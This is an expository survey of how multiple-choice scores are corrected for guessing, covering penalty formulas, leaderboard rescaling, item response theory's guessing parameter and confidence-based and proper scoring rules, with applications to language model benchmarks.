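Frary points out that if people skip only the questions where they can't rule out any option, their corrected scores are still, apart from luck, a linear function of the scores they would have got by answering everything.

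The ranking can change if some questions have more options than others. In that case, testers score each question separately, giving 1 for a right answer and −1/(k − 1) for a wrong answer to a question with k options. *STEER-ME* (2025) does this for questions about microeconomics, and *MuseBench* (2026) does it for questions about audiovisual art.

On a question with k options, a right answer scores k/(k − 1) points more than a wrong one, which is 2 points with two options but only 1.11 with ten. The questions that are easiest to guess therefore have the most weight. Suppose a test has 50 two-option questions and 50 ten-option questions, and two models each get 70 right. The first gets 45 of the two-option questions and 25 of the ten-option questions right, for a corrected score of 62.2. The second gets 35 of each right and scores 53.3.

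Leaderboards face the same issue when they average several benchmarks. In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, began rescaling the scores on its Open LLM Leaderboard so that random guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 100. The forum post *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores* reported a score of 18.61% for Llama 2 7B on the ten-option MMLU-Pro, while the leaderboard showed 9.57. The two figures agree, since (18.61 − 10)/90 is 9.57%.

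Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that raw averages had made MMLU-Pro look harder than GPQA. After rescaling, GPQA looked harder, because most models were close to its chance level of 25%. Alina Lozovskaia, a leaderboard maintainer, said in InfoQ's *Hugging Face Upgrades Open LLM Leaderboard v2 for Enhanced AI Model Comparison* (2024) that rescaling gives more weight to harder benchmarks, where models score close to random. But the extra weight depends only on the chance level. One more point of raw accuracy adds 1.33 points to the rescaled score on GPQA, 1.11 on MMLU-Pro and 1 on a free-answer mathematics test, however hard that test is.

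The effect of rescaling also depends on how scores below chance are treated. Hugging Face illustrates rescaling with two imaginary models. One scores 0 on a free-answer test and 52 on a two-option test, and the other scores 10 and 40. The first has the higher raw average, 26 against 25, but Hugging Face says that rescaling puts the second ahead. That is true only if a below-chance score counts as zero. The formula turns 52 into 4 and 40 into −20, so the averages are 2 and −5 and the first model stays ahead. If the −20 becomes 0, the second model leads by 5 to 2. Raising negative scores to zero also gives blind guessers a positive average, because it removes the negative scores that would cancel out their lucky ones.

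Other researchers keep the negative values. CORE, which averages scores over 22 tasks and is used to compare ways of training models, sets chance at 0 and perfect accuracy at 1, as *Recycling the Web* (2025) explains. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) treats a negative score on this scale as worse than chance.

All of these methods need the right chance level. *FactoryBench* (2026) tests models on sensor data from industrial robots and corrects for chance across several question formats. On one type of question, a simple baseline with no language model scored 37.2% after correction, which would be impossible if the assumed chance level were right. Part of every model's score on those questions must therefore come from the scoring method. The same problem arises when multiple-choice options contain hints, because the formula should then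 use the model's real rate of lucky guesses instead of 1/k.

### Announcing the penalty in advance

Testers can also announce before the test that they will deduct 1/(k − 1) points for each wrong answer, where k is the number of options, and nothing for a skipped question. Barrow (2015), in *Outer space*, shows that this penalty makes a blind guess worth zero on average. With five options, the guesser has a 1/5 chance of gaining a point and a 4/5 chance of losing a quarter of a point, so the expected gain and loss cancel out.

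An informed guess raises the expected score despite the penalty. Someone who rules out one of four options and guesses among the rest can expect 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of a point. In general, ruling out m of the k options is worth m/((k − m)(k − 1)) points, so ruling out two of four is worth 1/3. *Using guess* (Sood, 2026), a guide to a statistics package, gives the example of someone who can't identify the prime minister of France but recognises one of the options as the king of Sudan. Sood doesn't count this as knowing the answer, but it still earns points on average. Only a heavier penalty would discourage such guesses.

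The formula also doesn't remove the effect of luck. Barrow calculates that the total score from T blind guesses has a variance of T/(k − 1). For model A's 40 guesses, this gives a standard deviation of about 3.7 points around its corrected score of 60. Foley (2016), in *Getting Lucky*, notes that someone who guesses at random on 100 four-option questions will get 30 or more right about 15% of the time. With 30 right answers, a person who knows nothing would get a corrected score of 6.7.

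For years, examiners who used the penalty told students not to guess. The psychometrician Frederick Davis objected in 1967 that students who ignored this advice were likely to do better than equally able students who followed it. In Frary's example, a student who can rule out one option on each of 15 four-option questions gains 1⅔ points by guessing. Later instructions therefore encouraged students to guess whenever they could eliminate an option or had a hunch.

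Some students still skip questions they should answer, because they are timid or wrongly believe that guessing will lower their score. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In a 1977 experiment by Cross and Frary, students who went back to questions they had skipped did better than chance, and their gains were related to personality. Angoff and Schrader found no good evidence of such gains in large samples in 1984, but Albanese reanalysed their results in 1986 and found above-chance success in one phase of the study. The answer affects whether the penalty is worth having. Lord proved that corrected scores are better estimates of ability if students would otherwise have answered the skipped questions at random. If they would have done better than chance, corrected scores partly measure their willingness to take risks.

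Language models can make the same mistake. In *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), researchers told 31 models about this penalty and let them abstain. Without the penalty, GPT-5 scored 93.8% on MMLU, which the formula corrects to 91.7%. With the penalty, it scored 92.0%. Command R+ scored 75.1% without the penalty, which corrects to 66.8%, but 61.8% with it. Command R+ abstained more than any other model, so it probably skipped questions on which guessing would have raised its expected score.

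The wording of the prompt may explain some of these differences. Llama 3.1 405B scored higher with the penalty than without it (79.6% against 68.9%), and rewording the ordinary instructions raised its score almost as much. On ARC, the penalty had little effect on how the models ranked. The rank correlation between scores with the penalty and ordinary accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.93 when the researchers only reworded the prompt.

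### Why exams adopted the penalty and dropped it

When multiple-choice tests became common, critics complained that students could guess the right answers and that scores were higher than on similar short-answer tests. The correction brought scores down to a more familiar level, according to Frary. But guessing only partly explained the higher scores, since students can often recognise an answer they couldn't produce.

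On a true-false test, the corrected score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a handbook from the 1920s, reports that two studies found this score less reliable than a plain count of right answers. A third found the corrected score more valid in four out of five exams with more than fifty questions. The two scores rank people identically if everyone answers every question, so these differences have to come from skipped questions or from differences between the groups tested.

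Freeman (1952), in *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, could draw no broad conclusion from the experiments done by then. Frary (1988) judged that the penalty's benefits and harms were both generally minimal. He recommended considering it only where many people would otherwise guess blindly on many questions, as on tests with severe time limits or very hard tests with a low pass mark.

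In *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023) found 21 scoring methods in 258 sources, with between −3 and +1 points for each question. On a five-option test, someone who knows half the answers could expect a score anywhere from −60% to 92%, depending on the method. Examiners can also leave the scores alone and raise the pass mark. If they want students to know 60% of the answers on a four-option test, they can set the pass mark at 70%.

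The best-known exam to use the penalty was the SAT, the American university admissions test. It had five-option questions and took off a quarter point for each wrong answer, as the formula prescribes. People called this a "guessing penalty", but Math with Bad Drawings' *The Lesson I Learned from Hating on the SAT's Guessing Policy* (2014) points out that the SAT could penalise only wrong answers, because it couldn't detect guesses.

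In March 2014 the College Board announced that it would drop the penalty in 2016. According to Education Week (2014), it wanted to discourage "extraneous test-taking strategies" and have students give their best answer to every question without fear of losing points. Inside Higher Ed described students playing "strategy games" about how many options they had to eliminate before a guess was worthwhile. Under the formula, eliminating one option is enough, though a guess then gains only 1/16 of a point on average.

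The changes also made the SAT more like the ACT, as The Christian Science Monitor's *College Board changes SAT to look a lot more like ACT* reported. The ACT had overtaken the SAT, with 1.8 million test-takers in the class of 2013 compared with 1.7 million. Because the College Board also cut the number of options from five to four, a blind guesser's expected score rose from zero to a quarter of the points. If everyone now answers every question, this increase does not affect how students compare with one another.

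### Using other people's answers, or a second round

The standard formula scores each test-taker using only that person's answers, but Chernoff (1962), in *The Scoring of Multiple Choice Questionnaires*, proposed using everyone's. Let p be the share of people who answer a question correctly and λ the share who know the answer. If the rest guess blindly among k options, p = λ + (1 − λ)/k, which a tester can solve for λ. Chernoff gives a wrong answer zero and a right answer λ/p, the probability that a person who answered correctly knew the answer.

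Suppose 70% of people get a four-option question right. Then λ is 0.6 and a right answer earns 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. If only 30% get it right, λ is about 0.07 and a right answer earns 0.22, because most of the people who got it right were guessing. Chernoff chose this rule because it minimises the mean squared error, the average squared difference between a person's score on the question and the truth (1 for knowing, 0 for not knowing). On the question that 70% get right, the error is about 0.086 with Chernoff's rule, compared with 0.133 for the standard correction.

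One drawback is that a person's score depends on who else took the test. For a language model, it would depend on which other models the tester included. The best and worst test-takers also get the same credit for a right answer, although the worst is more likely to have guessed it. Chernoff also found fundamental difficulties in combining scores for single questions into an exam score.

Chernoff also extended his approach to partial knowledge. In *A New Scoring Algorithm for Multiple-Choice Tests*, Strashny (2002) developed a method that allows for misinformation as well. In *Are We Correct for Guessing in the Wrong Direction?*, Wainer (1981) argued for reversing the direction of most corrections, which tend to penalise the test-taker. Any such method has difficulty because different mixtures of knowledge and guessing can produce the same accuracy, as they do for models A and B.

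A second round of answers provides more information. Sood studies how much people learn, for example from a course. Suppose a class knows 20% of the answers before the course and 60% afterwards. With four options per question and random guessing on the rest, its average score rises from 40% to 70%. The 30-point gain understates the 40 points of real learning because the students guessed on more questions before the course.

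Applying the standard correction to both rounds would fix this if all the guesses were blind. Sood's package can also estimate the rate of lucky guesses from how the answers change. The simplest version assumes that nobody forgets anything, so an answer that goes from right to wrong must have been a lucky guess followed by an unlucky one. In the example, 30% of the answers are wrong in the second round, and a quarter of those (7.5% of all answers) were right in the first, so the estimated rate of lucky guesses is 25%.

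Another 37.5% of the answers go from wrong to right. About 7.5% of all answers should do so by luck alone, the same share that went from right to wrong. Subtracting them leaves 30%. People who learned an answer had a 75% chance of getting it wrong beforehand, so the share of answers learned is 30%/0.75 = 40%.

This method allows guesses to succeed at rates other than 1/k, but it assumes that people guess afresh in each round. A language model that always takes the most probable token would repeat its guesses if a tester asked it the same questions twice. None of its right answers would turn wrong, so the method would estimate the rate of lucky guesses as zero and count every lucky guess as knowledge.

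## Can item response theory separate guessing from ability?

The correction for guessing uses only how many questions a test-taker got right and wrong. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from psychometrics, also uses which questions they got right and wrong. It estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' properties together from the pattern of answers. A weak test-taker who gets a very hard question right probably guessed, while a strong one probably knew the answer.

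### Adding a floor for guessing

The simplest version of item response theory, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, both measured in units called logits. The probability of a right answer is σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. This probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 88% when ability is two logits higher and 12% when it is two logits lower.

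The two-parameter version adds a discrimination parameter a for each question, so the probability becomes σ(a(θ − b)). The larger a is, the more steeply the chance of success rises with ability around b. When a is near zero, strong and weak test-takers do about equally well.

Under both formulas, the chance of success falls towards zero for very weak test-takers. That is wrong for multiple choice, where blind guessers still score at chance level. The three-parameter version therefore adds a floor c, the lower asymptote:

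P = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

Psychometricians usually call c the guessing parameter. *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (2026) explains that they typically assume it is close to the chance level.

On a four-option question with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0.25, a test-taker with ability 3 answers correctly with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.88 = 0.91, and one with ability −1 with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.34. On one reading of the formula, a test-taker knows the answer with probability σ(a(θ − b)) and otherwise guesses, succeeding at rate c. On that reading, 3% of the right answers at ability 3 are lucky guesses, compared with 65% at ability −1. But Chernoff's scoring rule gives both test-takers the same credit for a right answer.

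A right answer to a hard question is weaker evidence of ability when the guessing parameter c is high. If c were 0, a test-taker with ability 1 would be 4.2 times as likely to get this question right as one with ability −1. With c at 0.25 the ratio is 1.8, and with c at 0.5 it is 1.3. A wrong answer is equally strong evidence at any value of c, because c reduces both test-takers' chances of a wrong answer by the same proportion. The weaker test-taker is always 1.8 times as likely to get the question wrong.

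This can separate the three models from the first section, which all have an expected score of 70. Suppose 60 of the 100 questions are easy (b = −1), 40 are hard (b = 1), and all have a = 1. Model A knows the answers to the easy questions and guesses blindly on the hard ones. Model B knows the answers to 40 of the easy questions and guesses between two options on the rest. Model C has a 0.7 chance of answering each question correctly. The last two columns give the ability that best fits each pattern of answers.

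| Model | Easy questions right (of 60) | Hard questions right (of 40) | Ability if c = 0 | Ability if c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| C | 42 | 28 | 0.83 | 0.05 |

With the guessing floor c at 0 and equal discrimination, estimated ability depends only on the number of right answers. With c at 0.25, right answers to hard questions count for less, and model A gets the higher estimate. But this happens only because the questions that A and B know are the easy ones. The floor is also the same for every test-taker, so the formula can't represent model B's 50% success rate on questions it doesn't know, and the extra successes are counted as ability.

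Right answers to hard questions can also count for more if those questions have higher discrimination. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) fitted the three-parameter formula to the results of more than 3,000 language models. Two of the models scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a commonsense test with two options per question, but one got an ability estimate of 1.2 and the other 0.6. The first model's estimate was higher because it did better on the harder questions, which also had higher discrimination.

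### Why c is hard to estimate

Most of the evidence about c comes from weak test-takers, because strong ones rarely need to guess. For example, the question above (a = 1, b = 1, c = 0.25) and an easier one with no floor (a = 0.84, b = 0.31, c = 0) have predicted success rates within two percentage points of each other at every ability between 0 and 3. The predictions differ clearly only for very weak test-takers. At ability −3, they are 26% for the first question and 6% for the second.

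Without test-takers weak enough to rely on guessing, a hard question that some test-takers guess correctly looks almost the same in the data as an easier question with no guessing. In a group of 100 test-takers, the standard error of a success rate near 50% is five points, which is far too large to detect a two-point gap.

Exam boards have much more data than language model studies. *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation* had an average of about 2,860 student responses per question, and at least 860 for each. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimated four parameters for each of 41,871 questions from the answers of 12 language models. Adding very weak models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Li and colleagues removed the weakest 0.1% of models because their near-zero results made the three-parameter estimates unstable.

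Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated benchmark results under 18,000 conditions, so they knew the true abilities and question parameters. Traditional estimation methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable rankings and question parameters when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed.

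Researchers can avoid some of these problems by setting c in advance. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted results from 114 models on about 19,000 questions. Estimating all of the roughly 80,000 parameters at once would have risked settling on a poor solution, so they first fixed c at 1/2 or 1/4, depending on the number of options, and estimated the models' abilities. They then held the abilities constant and estimated c for each question. They note that c can be below chance when a distractor attracts many models. Fixing c at chance makes the estimation easier, but it means assuming again that all guesses are blind.

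### Discarding answers to questions that are too hard

Some psychometricians in the Rasch tradition leave out the guessing parameter c and discard the answers most likely to be guesses. They estimate abilities and difficulties, delete every answer to a question more than one logit above the test-taker's ability, and then estimate both again. The Rasch formula predicts 27% success at that cut-off, close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so a right answer to an even harder question could easily be luck.

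The Johnson O'Connor Research Foundation's vocabulary tests provide an example, with 1,294 five-option questions and 7,711 students. On questions far too hard for them, students' success rate levelled off at about 15%, although the Rasch formula predicted it would keep falling. Random guessing would have produced 20%, so some students must have been doing something else, such as being misled by distractors. Lucky guesses had raised the estimated abilities of some weak students, who then did worse than predicted on questions matched to those estimates. Discarding answers to questions that were too hard, and to very easy ones where students might have made careless mistakes, brought the predictions much closer to the results.

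This method also discards right answers that came from partial knowledge, and it needs an initial estimate of ability, which the lucky guesses have already distorted.

Adaptive tests can avoid many guesses by asking fewer questions that are too hard. After each answer, Li and colleagues' system, ATLAS, updates its estimate of a model's ability and picks the next question at random from the five with the most Fisher information, which measures how much an answer would narrow down the ability. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, give the three-parameter formula:

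information = a² × (P − c)² × (1 − P) / ((1 − c)² × P).

For the example question and a test-taker with ability −1, the Fisher information is 0.105 if the guessing parameter c is 0 but only 0.028 if c is 0.25. An adaptive test that selects the most informative questions therefore tends to avoid those where a right answer would probably be a guess.

### What c measures in language models

Adding the guessing parameter c improves predictions slightly. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid a fifth of language models' answers at a time and used the rest to predict which hidden answers were right. The Rasch formula predicted correctly 80.9% of the time, the two-parameter formula 81.6%, and the three-parameter formula, which includes c, 82.3%. Adding an upper limit on the chance of a correct answer, for questions that even strong models may get wrong, made almost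 no further difference.

Li and colleagues got mixed results when they ran ATLAS with and without c. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, in predicting a model's accuracy on the whole benchmark from a short adaptive test at their strictest precision setting.

| Benchmark | Error with c | Error without c | Questions asked with c | Questions asked without c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
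| TruthfulQA | 2.3 | 4.9 | 48 | 61 |
| ARC | 3.2 | 6.8 | 89 | 135 |
| HellaSwag | 2.0 | 3.5 | 41 | 81 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 | 3.6 | 70 | 100 |
| WinoGrande | 4.8 | 2.5 | 70 | 198 |

The small difference on GSM8K makes sense because its mathematics problems have free-form answers, which are hard to guess. The guessing parameter c should matter most on WinoGrande, where a blind guess is right half the time, but the predictions there were better without it. The version without c used nearly three times as many questions, which probably explains part of its advantage.

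Even where c improves predictions, it may not measure guessing. Li and colleagues warn that in language models it may reflect memorisation, a preference for certain answers, the wording of the prompt, how the model generates text, or learned shortcuts. *Microstate Response Model* (2026) treats each right or wrong answer as the result of an unknown number of hidden reasons. Its formula becomes the three-parameter formula if guessing is one of those reasons, but other reasons could produce the same minimum probability of a right answer.

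Zhou and colleagues' results support the warning. The average c was highest on three multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, as one would expect from guessing. But it was higher on HumanEval than on GPQA-Diamond, even though GPQA-Diamond questions have four options and HumanEval requires working programs, which a model can hardly write by luck. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusually high values may indicate questions the models saw in training. Even the weakest of the 12 models might also have been able to answer some questions properly, which would raise c too.

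The formulas also assume that a model with higher ability has a better chance on every question. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found clear exceptions in the results of 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. On one task, two versions of Mistral 7B got almost the same number of questions right, but one was about 30 percentage points more accurate than the other when the right answer was A and about 35 points less accurate when it was C.

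The guessing parameter, c, is set for each question, not for each language model, so it can't represent differences in how models guess. Luo and colleagues instead estimated how much of each model's score came from doing better on questions with particular right answers. When they removed that part, two models whose totals differed by 14 right answers out of 5,761 moved hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions. Some of what they removed could reflect knowledge, since questions with different right answers may differ in content.

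### Whether question parameters carry over to other languages

If c measured blind guessing, it should be near zero for free-answer questions and should hardly change when a multiple-choice question is translated. Dhar and colleagues fitted separate formulas to translations of two benchmarks, using about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The benchmarks were MGSM, a set of free-answer mathematics problems in 11 languages, and a version of MMLU in seven languages.

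Dhar and colleagues measured how closely the rankings of questions agreed across languages, with 1 meaning identical rankings. With the three-parameter formula, agreement on MGSM was 0.52 for difficulty, 0.41 for the guessing parameter c and 0.18 for discrimination. On MMLU, c again came between the other two overall. They take this as a sign that chance-level success is one of the more stable properties of a question. This is plausible for MMLU, but MGSM has almost no chance-level success to measure. Its estimates of c must partly reflect something else that survives translation, perhaps how easily a weak model can solve the problem.

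Difficulty was the most stable parameter, yet it differed significantly from its English value for 48% of the MGSM questions and 32% of the MMLU questions. The researchers couldn't run the same test on the guessing parameter, c, because they had too few models.

Using c to select questions did not help either. Dhar and colleagues kept the half of the MMLU questions that were most informative under each formula, then ranked models that had not been used to fit it. With the Rasch formula, the ranking matched the full benchmark's almost perfectly (a median rank correlation of 1.00). With the three-parameter formula, the correlation was 0.69, about the same as for a random selection. Using only that formula's difficulty estimates gave 0.89, adding discrimination lowered this to 0.78, and adding c lowered it to 0.69.

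### Giving every option its own curve

A formula that records only right and wrong answers ignores which distractor a model chose. Fei and colleagues developed the LLM Nominal Response Model (LLM-NRM) to use this information. It builds on a 1972 formula by the psychometrician Darrell Bock, in which each option has a score of

a_k × θ + h_k.

Here h_k is the basic appeal of option k, and a_k is how much its appeal grows with ability. The probability of choosing an option is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the options.

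Suppose a question has a correct option (a = 1, h = 0), a tempting distractor (a = 0, h = 0.4) and an absurd one (a = −1, h = −0.4).

| Ability | Chooses right option | Chooses tempting distractor | Chooses absurd distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 23% | 75% |
| 0 | 32% | 47% | 21% |
| 2 | 82% | 17% | 1% |

Choosing a tempting distractor is evidence of more ability than choosing an absurd one. In an ARC question whose right answer was "the Sun", Fei and colleagues found that "Saturn" attracted models with partial knowledge.

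They added three terms for the habits of language models. Sharpness, s, multiplies all of a model's option scores, which makes it more or less confident without changing its order of preference. A position term, δ_k, allows for a constant preference for certain answer positions. The third is a fallback gate, G, which grows as a question's difficulty exceeds the model's ability:

G = σ(w − κ(θ − b)).

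The difficulty b comes from the option curves, while w and κ are the same for all models and questions. With w = 0 and κ = 1, for example, G would be 0.12 for a question two logits below a model's ability and 0.88 for one two logits above it. The final score of an option is

(1 − G) × s × (a_k × θ + h_k + δ_k) + G × ρ_k,

where ρ_k is the model's fallback preference for that answer position. On an easy question, the content of the options mostly determines the choice. On a very hard one, the model's favourite positions do.

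Fei and colleagues fitted this to 189 models and 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. The models came from 64 open-weight families, with 70 million to 235 billion parameters, and also included recent frontier-scale systems such as DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Kimi-K2.6. They switched off reasoning and used the probability of each option at the first answer token.

LLM-NRM predicted whether hidden answers were right 84.0% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the best formula that used only right and wrong answers. It predicted the chosen option 70.7% of the time, compared with 64.3%. The researchers calculated that knowing which distractor a model chose roughly doubled the information from each question. For 48 of the models, the ability estimates had a rank correlation of 0.92 with Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbot replies. The correlation for plain accuracy was 0.87.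 This supports the ability scale as a whole, but people's preferences don't show which answers were guesses.

Removing the gate lowered the share of correct predictions only from 83.95% to 83.80%, and removing sharpness or the position term had a similarly small effect. Removing all three lowered it to 81.6%, a drop about six times the sum of the separate losses. The terms' effects therefore seem to overlap considerably, and the other two can largely make up for a missing gate. If a model had no favourite positions, the gate would only make its preferences weaker on hard questions, much as lower sharpness would.

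There are other reasons to think that the gate fits guessing without identifying it. Its fallback preferences cover only answer positions, so an informed guess between two plausible options shows up in the option curves as ability. Because w and κ are shared, two models with the same estimated ability always have the same G on a given question, even if one knows the answer and the other is guessing. G also isn't the probability that an answer was a guess, because it blends the option scores rather than the probabilities. A direct test would need questions on which researchers already knew a model was guessing, such as ones that leave out the evidence needed to answer them.

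Switching off reasoning also limits the results to a model's immediate preferences. A model that first works through a problem may become certain of an answer it would otherwise have guessed.

### Using probabilities in place of right and wrong answers

A simpler way to reduce the effect of luck is to score each answer by the probability the model gave to the right option. A right answer with a probability of 0.28 then earns 0.28 points instead of 1. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) uses these scores in the two-parameter formula, together with right and wrong answers from models whose probabilities are unavailable.

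Fractions remove random variation but not the average credit for guessing. Models A, B and C still get 70 points each if their probabilities are calibrated. Takayama and Shimizu's formula has no guessing parameter c. It therefore predicts that a very weak model's probability for the right option will approach zero, although a model with no knowledge of the answer would give each of four options 0.25.

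In simulations, using probabilities made the estimates more precise. Adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with only right and wrong answers improved the estimates of the questions' parameters slightly more than adding another 100 models with only right and wrong answers. But adding right and wrong answers to a set of probabilities could make the estimates worse, because the method weights both equally even though right and wrong answers are noisier.

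Takayama and Shimizu then combined MMLU results for 6,544 entries from two leaderboards, one recording probabilities and the other recording whether each answer was right. The 22 models on both leaderboards generally got higher ability estimates from their right and wrong answers than from their probabilities. When they gave full credit whenever the right option had the highest probability, average accuracy on the first leaderboard came much closer to that on the second. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 and the other three 0.2 each earns a full point under ordinary scoring, so some of the difference probably comes from informed guesses. The leaderboards also used different prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

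The fitted discrimination values suggest that guessing was most common in mathematics. Discrimination was zero for 121 of the 270 questions in high school mathematics and 58 of the 100 in college mathematics, but for only 5 of the 193 in high school government and politics. Stronger models did no better than weaker ones on the zero-discrimination questions, as one would expect if nearly all the models were guessing, though a wrong answer key could have the same effect. Both leaderboards scored the models on an immediate answer, so the models could not work through the calculations first.

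## What do confidence and elimination scores measure?

Item response theory infers guessing from patterns of right and wrong answers. Besides asking for an answer, testers can also ask which options are wrong, how sure the test-taker is, how likely each option is to be correct, or what the next choice would be if the first is wrong. Psychometricians designed scoring schemes for all four kinds of question for use with students, and researchers have recently tried them on language models.

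### Crossing out wrong options

In elimination testing, test-takers mark every option they think is wrong. *Check The Scoreboard* traces the method to a 1956 paper by Coombs, Milholland and Womer. In its simpler version, the score is the share of wrong options eliminated, or zero if the right option is eliminated too. Someone who can rule out two of four options gets 2/3 of a point for certain. On an ordinary test, the same person would have to guess between the other two, for one point or none.

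This rule still rewards blind guessing. Someone who crosses out m of k options at random leaves the right one standing with probability (k − m)/k, so the expected score is

m/(k − 1) × (k − m)/k.

With four options, crossing out two at random scores 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of a point on average, more than the 1/4 from a blind pick on an ordinary test. With ten options, crossing out five at random scores 0.28 on average, nearly three times the 0.10 from a blind pick.

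A second version gives 1/(k − 1) points for each distractor eliminated and deducts a full point for eliminating the right option. If an option has probability p of being right, crossing it out earns an average of (1 − p)/(k − 1) − p points. That is positive only if p is below 1/k, so blind guessers gain nothing on average, and test-takers with some knowledge should cross out the options they think have less than a 1/k chance of being right. *Check The Scoreboard* gave models a prompt with a slightly harsher rule, a penalty of k points against one point per distractor. With four options, that lowers the cut-off from 25% to 20%.

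### Three levels of confidence

In confidence-based marking, the test-taker gives one answer and a confidence level. Gardner-Medwin's *Confidence-Based Marking* describes the scheme that University College London introduced for medical students in 1994.

| Confidence level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Average mark if the probability of being right is p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 1 | 0 | p |
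| 2 (medium) | 2 | −2 | 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 |
| 3 (high) | 3 | −6 | 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6 |

Levels 1 and 2 give the same expected mark when p = 4p − 2, or p = 2/3. Levels 2 and 3 do so when 4p − 2 = 9p − 6, or p = 0.8. Someone who is 70% sure can expect 0.7 marks at level 1, 0.8 at level 2 and 0.3 at level 3, so they score highest on average by being honest and choosing level 2.

Small changes to the marks can remove this incentive. Gardner-Medwin criticises a similar scheme with penalties of 1, 2 and 3. Its average mark is the confidence level times (2p − 1), so the best choice is always either level 3 or no answer. Students who honestly report low confidence get fewer marks than those who bluff.

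University College London used its scheme mainly for true-false questions, where p is never below 0.5. With more options, level 1 covers everything from a blind guess to a probability of 2/3. For such questions, Gardner-Medwin tried penalties of 0, 1 and 4, which move the switching points to 1/2 and 3/4. *Check The Scoreboard* used the true-false marks on questions with four or more options, so a model would choose level 1 both for a blind guess and for a guess between two remaining options.

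The average mark depends on both accuracy and judgement. Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking*, a guide for users of the online learning platform, separates the two by comparing a student's average with the baseline they would get by choosing one appropriate certainty level for every answer. At 80% accuracy, the baseline is 1.2 marks, so a student who averages 1.5 is 0.3 above it and gets a bonus of three percentage points. The three models from the first section all have 70% accuracy, which gives a baseline of 0.8. If they judge their own chances correctly, model A averages 1.9, model B 1.5 and model C 0.8, so their bonuses are 11, 7 and 0 percentage points.

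The scheme made exam scores more consistent. Gardner-Medwin estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that is not random error, in six exams, each with about 350 students and 250–300 true-false questions. It averaged 0.925 for confidence marks and 0.873 for the percentage of right answers. The results did not differ significantly between men and women. Students were more cautious in exams than in practice tests.

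The penalties also reflect a value judgement. Gardner-Medwin considers a firm misconception far worse than acknowledged ignorance, and a confident error cancels two confident right answers. Two models that know the same number of answers can therefore get very different marks.

### A probability for every option

Three levels are a coarse scale. In 1965 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued that test-takers should instead give a probability for every option, because this would reveal levels of partial knowledge. *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items* (Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys, 1978) explains his view that the problem is to find out how much people know, without needing to draw a line between knowledge and guessing. In the paper's example, someone asked for the meaning of "whelp" gives 0.6 to "puppy", 0.4 to "duck" and zero to the other three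 options.

Scoring an answer by the probability it gives to the right option rewards exaggeration. If the true probabilities are 0.6 for "puppy" and 0.4 for the other option, reporting them gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Reporting a probability of 1 for "puppy" raises the expected score to 0.6.

A proper scoring rule is one under which test-takers get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The best known is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the reported probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). Suppose someone believes that an option has probability q of being right but reports r. The expected squared difference is

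q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The reported probability r affects only the first term, which is zero when r = q. This is true for every option, so reporting honestly gives the smallest expected total. Subtracting half the total from 1 gives a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. On that scale, the honest answer about "whelp" has an expected score of 0.76, while putting all the probability on "puppy" has an expected score of 0.6.

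The logarithmic score is also proper. Poizner and colleagues used a version that awards 1 + log₁₀(x), where x is the probability given to the right option. Certainty in the right answer earns 1, a probability of 0.5 earns 0.70, and 0.25 earns 0.40. With two options, the expected score is highest where q/r = (1 − q)/(1 − r), so again r = q.

The two rules differ most in how much they penalize confident errors. If the right option gets a probability of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, the logarithmic score is 0, −1 or −2. At a probability of zero it would be minus infinity, so testers have to set a minimum. The Brier score changes little over the same range, because the squared difference for the right option rises from 0.81 to nearly 1. A single confident error can therefore worsen an average logarithmic score much more than an average Brier score. The Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability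 is spread over the wrong options, which the logarithmic score ignores.

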